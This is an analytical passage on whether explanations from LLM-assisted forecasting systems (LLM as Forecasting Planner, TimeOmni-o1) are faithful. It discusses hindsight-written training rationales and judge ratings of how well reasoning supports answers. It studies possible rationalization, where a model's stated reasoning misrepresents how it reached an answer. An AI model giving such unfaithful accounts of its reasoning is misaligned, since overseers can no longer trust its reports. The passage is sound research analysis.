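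In *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a numerical model produces all the forecast values, and a language model evaluates them without changing them. The numerical model proposes several ways the series could continue, and the language model ranks them by how well they fit the text. The numerical model then extends the chosen continuation to a complete forecast, which the language model scores from 0 to 9. A search program repeats this many times, using the earlier scores to decide which continuations to explore.

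The rankings and scores record how the system selected its forecast, and an explanation could cite them accurately. When the system has to return a single forecast, it takes the five best-rated candidates and picks the one closest to the center of all the candidates. A summary such as "This forecast fit the heat-wave warning best" could therefore be false, because the selected forecast may not be the best-rated one. The record also doesn't show why the language model gave a score or why the numerical model proposed the candidate curves.

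### Training explanations written with hindsight

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the reference texts that were used to train TimeOmni-o1 to reason about forecasts, and it had access to the future values. Zhang and colleagues told it to base the reasoning only on the event and the history and not to quote any future value. But they also told it to identify the affected period, state the conclusion, and write the reasoning last.

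In one sample, an energy company's share price rises after it announces a cash payment to investors. In the reference reasoning, the payment is good news, so the price should rise from a calm base. If the price had fallen, the same model could have written that investors had hoped for more. Two reviewers approved 97.7% of the forecasting texts they checked, but one of their criteria was agreement with what happened. Like TFRBench's filter, this criterion favors reasoning that turned out to be right.

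TimeOmni-o1 writes its reasoning before each new forecast, without access to future values, so hindsight in the training data doesn't make that reasoning unfaithful. The risk is that it learned to imitate confident explanations that lead to a known result. The training may also help explain the result of the editing test. The instructions in the reference texts matched the real future, so Chronos-2 could forecast better in training by following them. Late in training, about 70% of the forecasting batches still used these texts instead of the language model's own. The system may respond less strongly to its own instructions, which are less reliable.

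### Weaker support for wrong answers

TimeOmni-o1 also answers questions about time series, such as how many sharp drops a series contains. For these questions, the language model writes both the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well the reasoning supported the answer in 844 cases. The average rating was 4.90 out of 5 for correct answers and 4.43 for wrong ones. They argue that this difference suggests the answers depend on the reasoning, because a rationalization would support wrong answers as strongly as correct ones.

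Under the opposite interpretation, which is at least as plausible, wrong answers get lower support because the model sometimes reasons toward one answer and gives another. If the answer always followed from the reasoning, a mistake in the reasoning would lead to a wrong answer that the reasoning fully supported. For example, a model that counts two drops instead of three and then answers "two" should score 5. If, for illustration, every text either fully supported its answer and scored 5 or didn't support it at all and scored 1, the averages would mean that the reasoning failed to support about 14% of the wrong answers and 2.5% of the correct ones.

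A model that rationalizes its answers could produce the same pattern, because it is harder to find good reasons for a wrong answer. The judge may also have contributed, because it saw the reference reasoning alongside the model's. It was told to ignore whether the answer was correct, but a visible mistake could still have lowered the rating.

The ratings can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities, because they are based only on comparisons of finished texts with finished answers. A better test would be to change the reasoning before the model answers. If the text lists three drops, an experimenter could delete one and have the model continue. An answer of "two" would show that the model used the list, while "three" would suggest that it got the number directly from the series.
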